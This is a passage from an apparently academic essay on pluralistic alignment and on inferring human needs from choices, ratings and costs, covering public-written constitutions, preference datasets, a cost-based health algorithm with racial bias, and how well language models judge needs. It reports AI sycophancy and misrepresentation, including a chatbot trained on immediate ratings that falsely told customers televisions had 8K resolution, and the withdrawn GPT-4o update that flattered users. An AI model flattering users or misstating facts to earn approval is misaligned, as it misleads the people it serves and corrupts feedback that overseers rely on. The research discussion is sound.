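Another approach is to look for an option that nobody has proposed yet. In 2022 DeepMind trained a language model to write consensus statements, and people preferred them to statements written by individual participants. The company's later Habermas Machine also drafts group statements, which people then rate. A system like this might suggest that the family try one cycle of chemotherapy and stop if their father is in distress. The siblings may not have thought of that, and all three might prefer it to a fight.

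Agreement on a statement can also be shallow. All three might rate "His comfort comes first" highly because each reads it differently, and they would find this out when the doctor asked for a decision. So a good test of such a system would examine what groups do afterward, as well as how much they like the text.

### Rules written by the public

A developer can also consult people once, in advance, about the rules a model should follow. *Constitutional AI* makes this practical. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses them to choose the better answer in each pair. These choices replace many of the human ratings used in ordinary RLHF.

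In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to help write such a list for a model from the developer Anthropic. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but it excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive entries, 275 statements remained.

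The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements. An algorithm first sorted the participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement then received a score for *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies together the estimated shares of each group that agree with it:

$$GAC(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

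The cut-off was 0.723. If 95 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one supported a statement, it would have the support of about 83 percent of participants but would score 0.57 and fail.

This partly answers *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus does protect a minority that votes differently across many statements, because the algorithm can detect it. It does much less for people whose needs are unusual in only one respect. Suppose a principle would harm people with a certain disability, who make up 5 percent of each of the two groups. If everyone else approves, the principle still scores about 0.90 and passes easily. In the actual experiment, the public's constitution did ask for answers that were accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, a specific concern that Anthropic's own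 constitution lacked.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics. On questions designed to reveal stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. It reflected the opinions of every American political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. A public that helps write the rules may ask for impartiality rather than for a model that reflects its opinions.

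The experiment shows that public input can change a model without damaging it. It provides less evidence about conflicting needs, because the constitution listed each principle separately and left the model to trade them off. "Respect the patient's wishes" and "prevent harm" could both pass with large majorities, but the daughter's question is difficult because the two conflict. Huang and colleagues say that choosing such trade-offs will need much more human input.

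### What large surveys of preferences found

Training a pluralistic system requires data on how people differ. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected such data for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They had 1,500 people born in 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rate the answers. Many of the conversations were about values or local controversies.

The ranking of the models depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. One model dropped seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven places among those from Africa. The researchers also simulated panels of 100 Americans choosing one model for everyone. Compared with representative panels, all-white panels chose models that suited the population better on average but suited non-white people worse. A developer who looked only at the average would have judged the all-white panels an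 improvement.

Even the best model for the US sample was people's favourite only 45 percent of the time when it appeared beside three rivals. That is well above the 25 percent expected by chance, so some models are more widely liked than others, but none won a majority. The participants were English-speaking online workers, and the models dated from 2023 and were told to keep answers under 50 words.

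Preference datasets are usually collected by having a model write a few answers and asking people to choose among them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that this method can miss what some people want. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want words about faith, and others would want a secular reply. If the model writes four secular replies, nobody's choice can show that they wanted a religious one.

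To measure this, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among hand-prepared answers that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and a language model's standard answer. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models write their own answers to the same prompts. In English, nearly all of these answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41 percent of people's preference scores. The main analysis left out cases where people picked the standard model answer, so this figure measures how well the values matched and does not mean that 59 percent of people were dissatisfied.

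The remedy was a simple change to the prompt. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time. When the prompt asked for four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 percent. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, which removes one technical obstacle to pluralistic training. But both datasets record which answers people like, not what a dying man or his family needs.

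*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on varied preferences produces models that people prefer. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned to compare four models without knowing which was which. The first was trained on everybody's pooled PRISM ratings. The second also learned a profile of the individual user. The third received a description of the user in its instructions, which is how companies typically personalise chatbots today. The fourth had no PRISM training and no information about the user.

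On the first answer, people chose the individually tuned model 31.8 percent of the time and the pooled one 28.5 percent, against 22.0 percent for the generic model and 17.7 percent for the one with a description. After full conversations, the two trained models ranked first about equally often, and the individual one kept a lead of about 1.5 points on a 100-point rating scale. (The model with a description did badly largely because it wrote shorter answers.)

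So most of the gain came from asking a varied group of people, and adapting to each person added little. Individual tastes might matter less than researchers had supposed, or a small model (here, 8 billion parameters) might be unable to learn much about a person from a few dozen ratings. The trained models also became more *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to agree with or flatter the user.

In the same study, GPT-4o often failed to predict individual preferences, which suggests that developers cannot reliably replace people with a language model. It received each participant's profile and actual conversations, but picked the person's favourite model only 40 percent of the time. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69 percent of the time. The simulation got the overall order of the models nearly right, but that does little for people whose views are unusual.

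### Living together without agreeing

All of these methods try to find out what people value so that a system can serve it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, think the more basic question is how people who disagree can live together. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write that the opinions are their own. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would eventually agree. They believe work on AI safety can drop this axiom, just as geometers can drop Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and still get a consistent geometry.

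In their view, diverse societies hold together through courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise. A litigant who loses obeys the ruling because she accepts the process, even if she still thinks the judge was wrong. They compare such a society to a patchwork quilt and say an AI system fails when its behavior doesn't suit the patch it is in.

They propose four design principles. A system should use context to distinguish a grieving daughter from a medical student. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, so that a Buddhist hospice's system might discuss death differently from a city hospital's. The system should keep adapting to feedback. And many overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, should share control over it.

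This amounts to accepting premise 3 of the argument for doubt, that no neutral rule settles every conflict, while denying that a society needs such a rule. It is a plausible account of how people avoid violence. It is less reassuring about whether their needs are met, because Leibo and colleagues list coercion, inertia and the self-interest of the powerful among the things that can make an arrangement stable. One of their examples of how cultures understand fairness is upholding established hierarchies, as in a caste system. A hospital that gave low-caste patients less pain relief might be following a stable local norm.

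Leibo and colleagues can answer that local norms must respect the constraints of the wider society, and that many political systems protect pluralism by condemning extreme acts. That leaves the difficult question of who sets those constraints. They answer that people negotiate them through institutions, as they always have. That seems right, but it means an AI system adapted to its community will be only as fair as those institutions, and patients often cannot choose which community's hospital an ambulance takes them to.

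### Objections to pluralistic alignment

An individual user may not see the variety in a system's answers across a whole population. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a system can express a wide range of views across its users while agreeing with each one. If the daughter tells a sycophantic chatbot she wants to stop the chemotherapy and her brother tells it he wants to continue, it will support both of them. Its answers then match the spread of opinion in the family exactly, but neither sibling has learned why the other disagrees.

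Vishwarupe and colleagues want systems to mark the limits of a view, point out conflicts between values, and change position only for a reason. In their small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on contested questions, both models tended to shift towards the user's view and seldom revised their positions in a principled way.

The objection is strong against steering and distributional matching but weaker against Overton pluralism, because Sorensen and colleagues allow a single answer to include the whole range of views, and a daughter who reads such an answer will see the disagreement. It then matters whether the system still presents that range when she pushes back. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that their remedy has a similar problem to the methods they criticise, since someone has to decide which changes of position count as principled.

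Kazeev and Phan (2026) object in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that the values people actually hold may be poor targets for alignment. In some places people treat bribery as an ordinary way to get things done, and a system that faithfully adapted to them would help with the bribes. They would train every system to be competent within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would permit pluralism only where these requirements are met. A chatbot could not, for example, exaggerate the benefits of chemotherapy to keep a patient's family hopeful, even if the family preferred it and the patient would continue treatment for longer.

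Defenders of pluralism can accept most of this. Sorensen and colleagues already let developers exclude answers on grounds such as safety, so the dispute is largely about which limits to set and how much priority to give them. The floor also doesn't settle the conflicts that matter most here. An accurate system has to tell the family that the treatment might add a few weeks, but accuracy doesn't determine whether those weeks are worth the sickness. Kazeev and Phan themselves treat pluralism as legitimate when the choice of goal is contested.

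The person using a system is often not the person with the most at stake. For example, a daughter may ask a system about her father's chemotherapy. Adapting more closely to her does not help him, and may harm him if her fear of losing him outweighs his wish to be left in peace. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the people affected by a system count alongside its users and developers, and that one must always ask for whom it is aligned. He notes that the communities most affected by predictive policing have the least access to ways of correcting a model's behaviour.

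A system could also represent absent people, by asking the daughter what her father used to say or by giving patients like him seats on the jury. This would help, but the designer would then be deciding how much weight other people deserve instead of adapting to the user. LaCroix concludes that such decisions belong to governance and that engineering alone cannot settle them.

Finally, someone must choose whom to consult and how. For Collective Constitutional AI, the researchers picked the country, screened the participants, wrote 21 starter statements, removed entries they considered irrelevant, and kept 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. Each decision was defensible, but another team could reasonably have chosen differently.

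The same is true of elections, where somebody draws the districts and words the ballot. Huang and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Iason Gabriel's suggestion that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure. They published their data and choices, so others can at least criticise them. But unlike voters, who can remove a government that draws the districts badly, the 1,002 participants had no power over what Anthropic did next.

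### Advice and allocation

Pluralism is most feasible when a system gives advice. A daughter can read three views about her father's treatment and adopt one, and another family can adopt a different one without affecting hers. A developer who leaves out a reasonable view can add it later without taking anything away from anyone. Most work on pluralistic alignment concerns such conversations, where the case against averaging people's views is strong.

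Suppose the local hospice has one free bed. The father is in severe pain but has a family to look after him at home. Another patient is in less pain but lives alone. A system that adapts to each family will just write a persuasive application for each patient. An Overton answer can list severity, isolation and time on the waiting list as reasonable grounds, but the staff must still rank them.

The hospice could try to be pluralistic over time. If 60 percent of local people would put pain first and 40 percent would put isolation first, it could allocate 60 percent of its beds by the first rule and 40 percent by the second, so that neither group's view would lose every time. But two patients in identical circumstances might get different answers in consecutive weeks, and the one who was refused could reasonably object that nothing about her case explained the difference.

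Pluralistic methods are more useful before a bed becomes free. Patients, carers and nurses could compare possible rules, and a system could draft compromises and show who objects to each. The hospice's board could then publicly adopt one. When the next bed is free, staff would apply that rule to everyone, including people who argued against it.

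## Can needs be learned from what people choose, say or cost?

Even after a hospice board has agreed that pain comes first, the staff have to find out who is in the most pain. Some patients play it down when asked, to avoid being a nuisance. Counting requests for morphine would miss a man who is in pain but won't ask for it because he fears addiction. What each patient's care cost last month is also an imperfect guide, because it depends partly on how far the patient lives from a clinic.

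An automated system faces the same difficulty, usually without being able to look at the patient. Databases don't record need itself, so the system learns from what people chose, how they rated something, what they wrote, or how much money others spent on them. These records often differ from need in a consistent direction. More data does not correct such errors, because they don't cancel out over many patients as random errors largely would.

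### Cost in place of illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are scarce, so hospitals use software to find the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

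At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm did not use race, but its developer had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and that target caused the problem. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All of them had insurance, but poorer patients often struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. Trust also affects how much care patients accept. In a randomised trial that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their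 doctor was Black.

Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $10,000 a year. The other cannot get time off work for appointments, and her care costs $8,200. An algorithm that ranks patients' needs by predicted cost would rank the first woman as needier, even if it predicted both bills to the dollar.

This is why the usual check could not reveal the fault. A developer tests a cost predictor by comparing predicted costs with actual ones, and this algorithm did well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If *R* is the score, *C* the cost and *H* the amount of illness, the study found

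$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{white}] \quad\text{but}\quad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

where *E* means the average. Insurance claims are enough to check the costs, but only a separate measure of illness can expose the inequality. Greater accuracy would not have helped either. Equally ill patients really did differ in cost, so a better cost predictor would have reproduced the difference more faithfully.

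### When more information makes things worse

Extra information can even improve a prediction of the proxy while worsening the prediction of need. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) give an example from policing in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Two men have three arrests each, and one lives where the police patrol heavily. He is more likely to be arrested again. But if the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, he has probably committed fewer offences than the other man, because each was more likely to lead to an arrest, and he will probably commit fewer in future. Adding his address therefore makes a forecast of arrests more accurate but a forecast of crime less accurate.

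They prove more generally that, in a linear model, developers should leave out a piece of information if it is related to the proxy and the real outcome in opposite directions once the other information is taken into account.

They then tested the idea on synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Both models predicted future costs, but one used only current health, while the other also used past spending and demographic details. The model that used only current health identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses, whatever the size of the programme. It also selected more Black patients. Past spending predicts future spending well partly because it reflects who can get to a doctor.

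### What a better target achieved

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the bias with a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

That figure comes from a simulation that removed the bias, and no actual algorithm reached it. The simulation compared patients by how ill they turned out to be, which a real system has to predict. To test different targets, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same kinds of data and changed only what they predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

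| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost almost doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, but was modestly worse at finding expensive patients. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients in that sample had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same risk scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess to 7,758.

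Doctors had corrected very little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health. Letting officials overrule a score helps only when they have some reason to suspect it is wrong.

In this case, a handful of researchers found the fault and largely removed it without inventing new mathematics, which is encouraging. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a later method could pick out the least biased of the three targets from a sample of just 1,024 patients. But somebody has to suggest the better target first. A count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy. Doctors can only record the illnesses of people they see, so the count probably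 misses some need among patients who have trouble getting care. It also doesn't measure who would benefit most from a nurse, which is what the hospital wanted to know.

### One behaviour, several explanations

Hospitals at least keep records of illness. Where there is no such record, a system may have to infer what people want from how they behave. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. An algorithm infers from someone's actions a *reward function*, which scores each outcome by how much she wants it.

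To do this, the algorithm has to assume something about how wants lead to actions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the usual assumption that people choose what they want but make random errors. Suppose a man with diabetes misses nine of his ten clinic appointments. The Bradley-Terry formula, which makes this assumption, scores staying at home about 2.2 points higher for him than going. If he misses ninety out of a hundred, the estimate is the same but more certain.

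His daughter has another explanation, which is that he wants to be well, but his terror of hearing that he will lose a foot always outweighs that wish. His errors are systematic, so they never cancel out.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching him for longer cannot settle the matter. They treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things. One is the reward function *R*. The other is a *planner* *p*, which turns rewards into actions and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = *p*(*R*), and many pairs produce the same π. The daughter's account fits the missed appointments, but so do these:

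- He wants to stay at home, and he is perfectly rational.
- He wants nothing in particular, and follows a routine that no reward would change.
- He wants to go, and always does the opposite of what he wants.

For any reward function, some planner yields exactly his behaviour. A system that tries to help him could therefore fail badly. Whatever it does, it falls short on some set of wants consistent with everything he has ever done, by at least half as much as the worst possible system could.

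Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The three odd explanations are very short, because each needs little more than a list of what he does. The daughter's is longer, because it has to specify his fear and when that fear overcomes his wish to be well. An explanation in which he wants to be ill and makes the opposite mistakes is about as short as hers. This part of the argument isn't fully rigorous, because it depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition.

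### Why people usually manage anyway

The daughter can make sense of her father's behavior because she assumes that people rarely want to lose a foot and that frightened people avoid what frightens them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions* and say that no system can deduce them from observation alone. They add that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so people must share many of these assumptions.

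A language model can acquire them from text. Its training data includes many descriptions of people who dread the doctor, with explanations from relatives, nurses and novelists. It therefore starts out strongly biased towards explanations like the daughter's and against the idea that her father is a perfect anti-rationalist. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on behaviour alone, but it also applies to human observers, who still learn a lot about what other people need.

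How well this works depends on whether the assumptions fit the person. People also often write as if patients who miss appointments don't care about their health. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out, for several standard models of behaviour, exactly what remains ambiguous and how wrong the model can be before the inferred wants become misleading. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone who is still working out how to get what she wants, as a newly diagnosed patient might be. They prove that an observer can infer her preferences under some assumptions about how she learns, but that no such guarantee is possible under others.

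Another solution is to ask people what they need. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that this can be necessary. Suppose two men have identical messages, purchases and movements, but one would accept a place in a care home and the other would refuse. A system that has only those records must recommend the care home to each man with the same probability, *q*. It is then right about the first man with probability *q* and about the second with probability at most 1 − *q*, so it is wrong at least half the time about at least one of them. Ten more years of such records would not help the system tell the men apart, but an honest answer from each of them would.

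What people say is also an imperfect guide to what they need. The man with diabetes may tell a chatbot that he is fine when he isn't, and he may prefer a chatbot that agrees with him.

### Approval now and regret later

Developers train most chatbots partly on people's approval of their answers. A person can usually judge at once whether an answer is pleasant and clear, but may not find out for months whether it was good advice. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how this delay affects training.

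In their main experiment, a chatbot advised customers in an online shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot, which had the product details. The researchers gave a score of 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product failed the requirement, and up to 1 if it was suitable, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option.

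One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. During training, customers' satisfaction rose while their actual results got worse and eventually became negative. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A customer who believes she has found the right television is happy and gives a good rating, even if she hasn't found it.

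In the other version, a language model simulated the purchase and told the rater whether the product met the requirement before asking for a rating. This can reduce the incentive to mislead even if the simulation is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Raising false hopes therefore doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

Language models supplied the ratings during training, but Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people:

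| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction barely differed between the two chatbots, so a company that looked only at ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. On average, customers of the other chatbot would have been better off buying nothing.

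These were small models in an artificial shop, where the requirement was explicit and anyone could check whether it was met. Medical advice is harder to judge. A patient with chest pain who wants to hear that it is indigestion will be pleased with a chatbot that agrees, and simulating what happens to her next requires a model that is good at medicine. Even hindsight ratings measure satisfaction, and she might still be happy with bad advice a month later because she was lucky or because nothing had gone wrong yet.

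### Flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The new version was very sycophantic. It praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another signal that limited flattery. Users in early trials had seemed to like the update, although some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. The pattern is similar to the one in the simulated shop, but this case involved real users.

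Flattering advice can also change what people are willing to do. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. If developers train on such ratings, they will reward advice that makes people less willing to repair their relationships.

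It is less clear how much ordinary training adds. Liang and colleagues ran their chatbots through an existing sycophancy test on which lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the hindsight version 0.667. Their theory predicts this order, but the differences are small, and all three models were fairly sycophantic. The sycophancy that the PRISM-X study and Vishwarupe and colleagues recorded in 2026 is consistent with these results. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and they can deliberately train models not to flatter.

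Sycophancy is mainly a problem for systems that give advice. A system that allocates flats doesn't depend on applicants' approval, but if its developers train it on the approval of the officials who read its assessments, it may learn to produce assessments they like. An overworked official may well prefer one that makes her decision easy.

### The reason behind a choice

Even a system that learned only from honest choices, with no flattery and no hidden costs, would have to work out why people made them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that understands her reason will look for any doctor who explains things well, but one that has learned only that she picks family doctors will steer her away from a specialist she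 would have liked.

The benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues deliberately makes a user's values coincide with other features of the options, such as formal wording. A language model first reads a series of choices in which, for instance, a user always prefers a formally worded option that avoids harm to an informally worded one that promotes justice. The wording is then swapped, and the model has to predict whether the same user would choose the informally worded option that avoids harm or the formally worded one that promotes justice. The researchers counted how often the model's prediction followed the value rather than the wording.

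Nine models followed the deeper value in only 30 percent of trials on average, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Every model scored below chance, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Giving the models forty examples worked no better than giving them five. Telling them explicitly to follow the deeper value raised the average to 33 percent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent, apparently because their reasoning was mostly about surface features.

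When the researchers told the language models which values were involved, the models matched options to values accurately. They struggled to infer a value that nobody had named, which is a narrower problem than not understanding values.

The models were not clearly wrong, either. In the examples, the wording predicted the user's choices just as well as the value did, and some people care about wording. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it is not always reasonable to predict that a user will follow the value. They do not report a human score on the same task. The people who checked the material predicted choices correctly 91 percent of the time, but they already knew which value the user preferred. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

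Still, the models favoured surface features rather than splitting their guesses evenly, which could matter in a housing office. Suppose that most of the families an office has rehoused urgently were fleeing violence, and that most of their applications came with a letter from a social worker. A system trained on those decisions might give higher scores to applications with a letter. A woman too frightened to contact a social worker would then get a low score, although she might be in more danger than anyone else on the list.

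### When the system changes what people want

Talking to a chatbot every evening may change what the man with diabetes wants, as well as reveal it. *Constructive Alignment* separates preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who he is, and his general values. These layers can conflict, and all of them can shift. Hunger and money worries make people favour immediate relief, and people often come to like an option more because they chose it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. Measuring a preference can also alter it. For example, people are more willing to accept a treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the probabilities are the same.

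Suppose the chatbot reassures the man each time he misses an appointment. After a year he no longer thinks of himself as avoiding the clinic. He says he prefers to manage on his own, and he means it. His choices, words and ratings now agree, so a system that learned from them would count his case as a success.

Avoiding all influence isn't realistic. A chatbot that talked him into going would also be changing his preferences, as anti-smoking campaigns do with wide public support. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system's influence is manipulation when it pushes someone into situations where he acts very badly by the standard of his own reward function. That definition seems sensible, but applying it requires knowing what the person really wants, and we cannot learn that from behaviour alone.

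His need is easier to determine than his preference. However content he has become, a blood test will show whether he still needs treatment, and nothing the chatbot says can change the result. This is a good reason to check systems against signs of harm as well as what people say they want. Other needs leave fewer signs. A widow who talks to a chatbot every night may gradually stop wanting visitors, and no similar test can show whether she still needs them.

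## How well do language models judge what a person needs?

A neighbour who knew the widow could probably still tell that she needed company, from how she talked about her Sundays or because she had stopped cooking. Nurses and social workers routinely make such judgments without a blood test. Optimists think language models can make them too, and in published comparisons the models have outscored university students, crisis-line volunteers and a professional ethicist. If a system judges needs at least as well as the official who would otherwise decide, its mistakes are no reason to prefer the official.

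### Emotional understanding

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. In two of the tests, the models had to identify what someone in a short story was feeling. A question might describe Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaving the company, then ask whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In the other three tests, the models had to judge how best to handle a feeling, either one's own or somebody else's.

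Each model took each test ten times in the winter of 2024–25. The models averaged 81 percent, while the people on whom psychologists had originally validated the tests averaged 56 percent. The questions for at least three of the tests are available online, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But a model that had only memorised the answers would struggle to write new questions of the same kinds, and ChatGPT-4 wrote ones that proved about as hard as the originals when 467 people took old and new versions of the tests.

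The human average is a fairly low standard, though, since it comes from students, university staff and paid online workers rather than nurses. Two of the tests also ask people what they would think or do, so someone who knows that brooding is useless but admits to doing it loses marks. The correct answers come from experts or psychological theories, so a high score shows agreement with those experts or theories.

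A bigger limitation is that each story contains the facts needed to answer the question. The question about Alfonso, for example, includes the fact that his supervisor was unpleasant. A woman applying for a flat may not say that she is afraid of someone, and a good housing officer has to notice that something is missing and ask. These tests are a useful measure of how well a model recognises a feeling from a description, but much of the difficulty in judging needs is getting an adequate description.

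### Compassion

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4's replies to ten first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, written by the researchers, with replies from five Toronto crisis line volunteers trained to respond to distress. In two of the four studies, the human replies came instead from five members of the public, whom the researchers had chosen from a group of ten for their compassionate writing.

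A total of 556 people read the replies in pairs. In all four studies they rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate and preferred them overall, even when labels showed which ones came from the AI. In an earlier study that Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe, health professionals judged ChatGPT's answers to medical questions on an internet forum to be better and more empathetic than doctors' answers. (ChatGPT's answers were also longer, and the doctors presumably had other things to do.)

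Strangers rated the replies, and the people who receive such replies seem harder to impress. In another experiment the paper describes, recipients felt more heard by AI replies than by human ones, but this advantage disappeared when they believed an AI had written the replies. With accurate labels, AI and human replies did equally well. The crisis volunteers were also at a disadvantage because they normally talk to callers by telephone and can ask questions.

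None of the ratings measured whether a reply had identified what the writer needed. Suppose a woman writes that she has barely slept since her baby arrived and feels like a fraud. One long, warm reply tells her that many mothers feel this way and that she is clearly doing her best. Another reply, two lines long, asks whether she has had thoughts of hurting herself. A stranger might well find the first more compassionate, but if the woman has postnatal depression, the second is much closer to what she needs.

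*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tests four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on the same clinical cases while varying the patient's statements, for example that quality of life matters more to her than its length. It separately records whether the answer acknowledges her values and how aggressive the recommended treatment is. An answer could easily acknowledge her values while the recommended treatment stays the same, and a study of perceived compassion would still count it as a success.

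### Moral advice

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Marginal Revolution's *GPT as ethical advisor* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a working paper that compared his advice with GPT-4's. People recruited online, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy rated the advice, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two in perceived usefulness.

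Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues then tested a newer model, GPT-4o, on 50 dilemmas. Scientific American reported that 900 people recruited online rated its advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder, perceived nuance was the only quality on which the two did not differ significantly. This looks like progress between models, although the two experiments used different raters and questions.

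Style could explain part of the advantage. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about a similar experiment, in which people compared GPT-4's moral reasoning with undergraduates'. The argument has less force against a related University of Pennsylvania study, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, because its researchers first showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write more like him. Prejudice in favour of machines is an unlikely explanation. When the university's business school asked people whether they would rather have advice from a human or a computer, 72 percent did not prefer the AI, Knowledge at Wharton reports.

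Even so, a model can match what people approve of and still be wrong. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. Such a system would repeat the common mistake that division always makes numbers smaller, so we wouldn't call it good at mathematics. The approval of thoughtful people may be the best evidence available for moral questions with no answer key, such as a dilemma about a wedding invitation. Judgments of need are easier to check, because a need involves harm, and harm often shows up later. For example, a researcher could follow the tired mother for six months and find out which reply helped.

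### Predicting one person's answers

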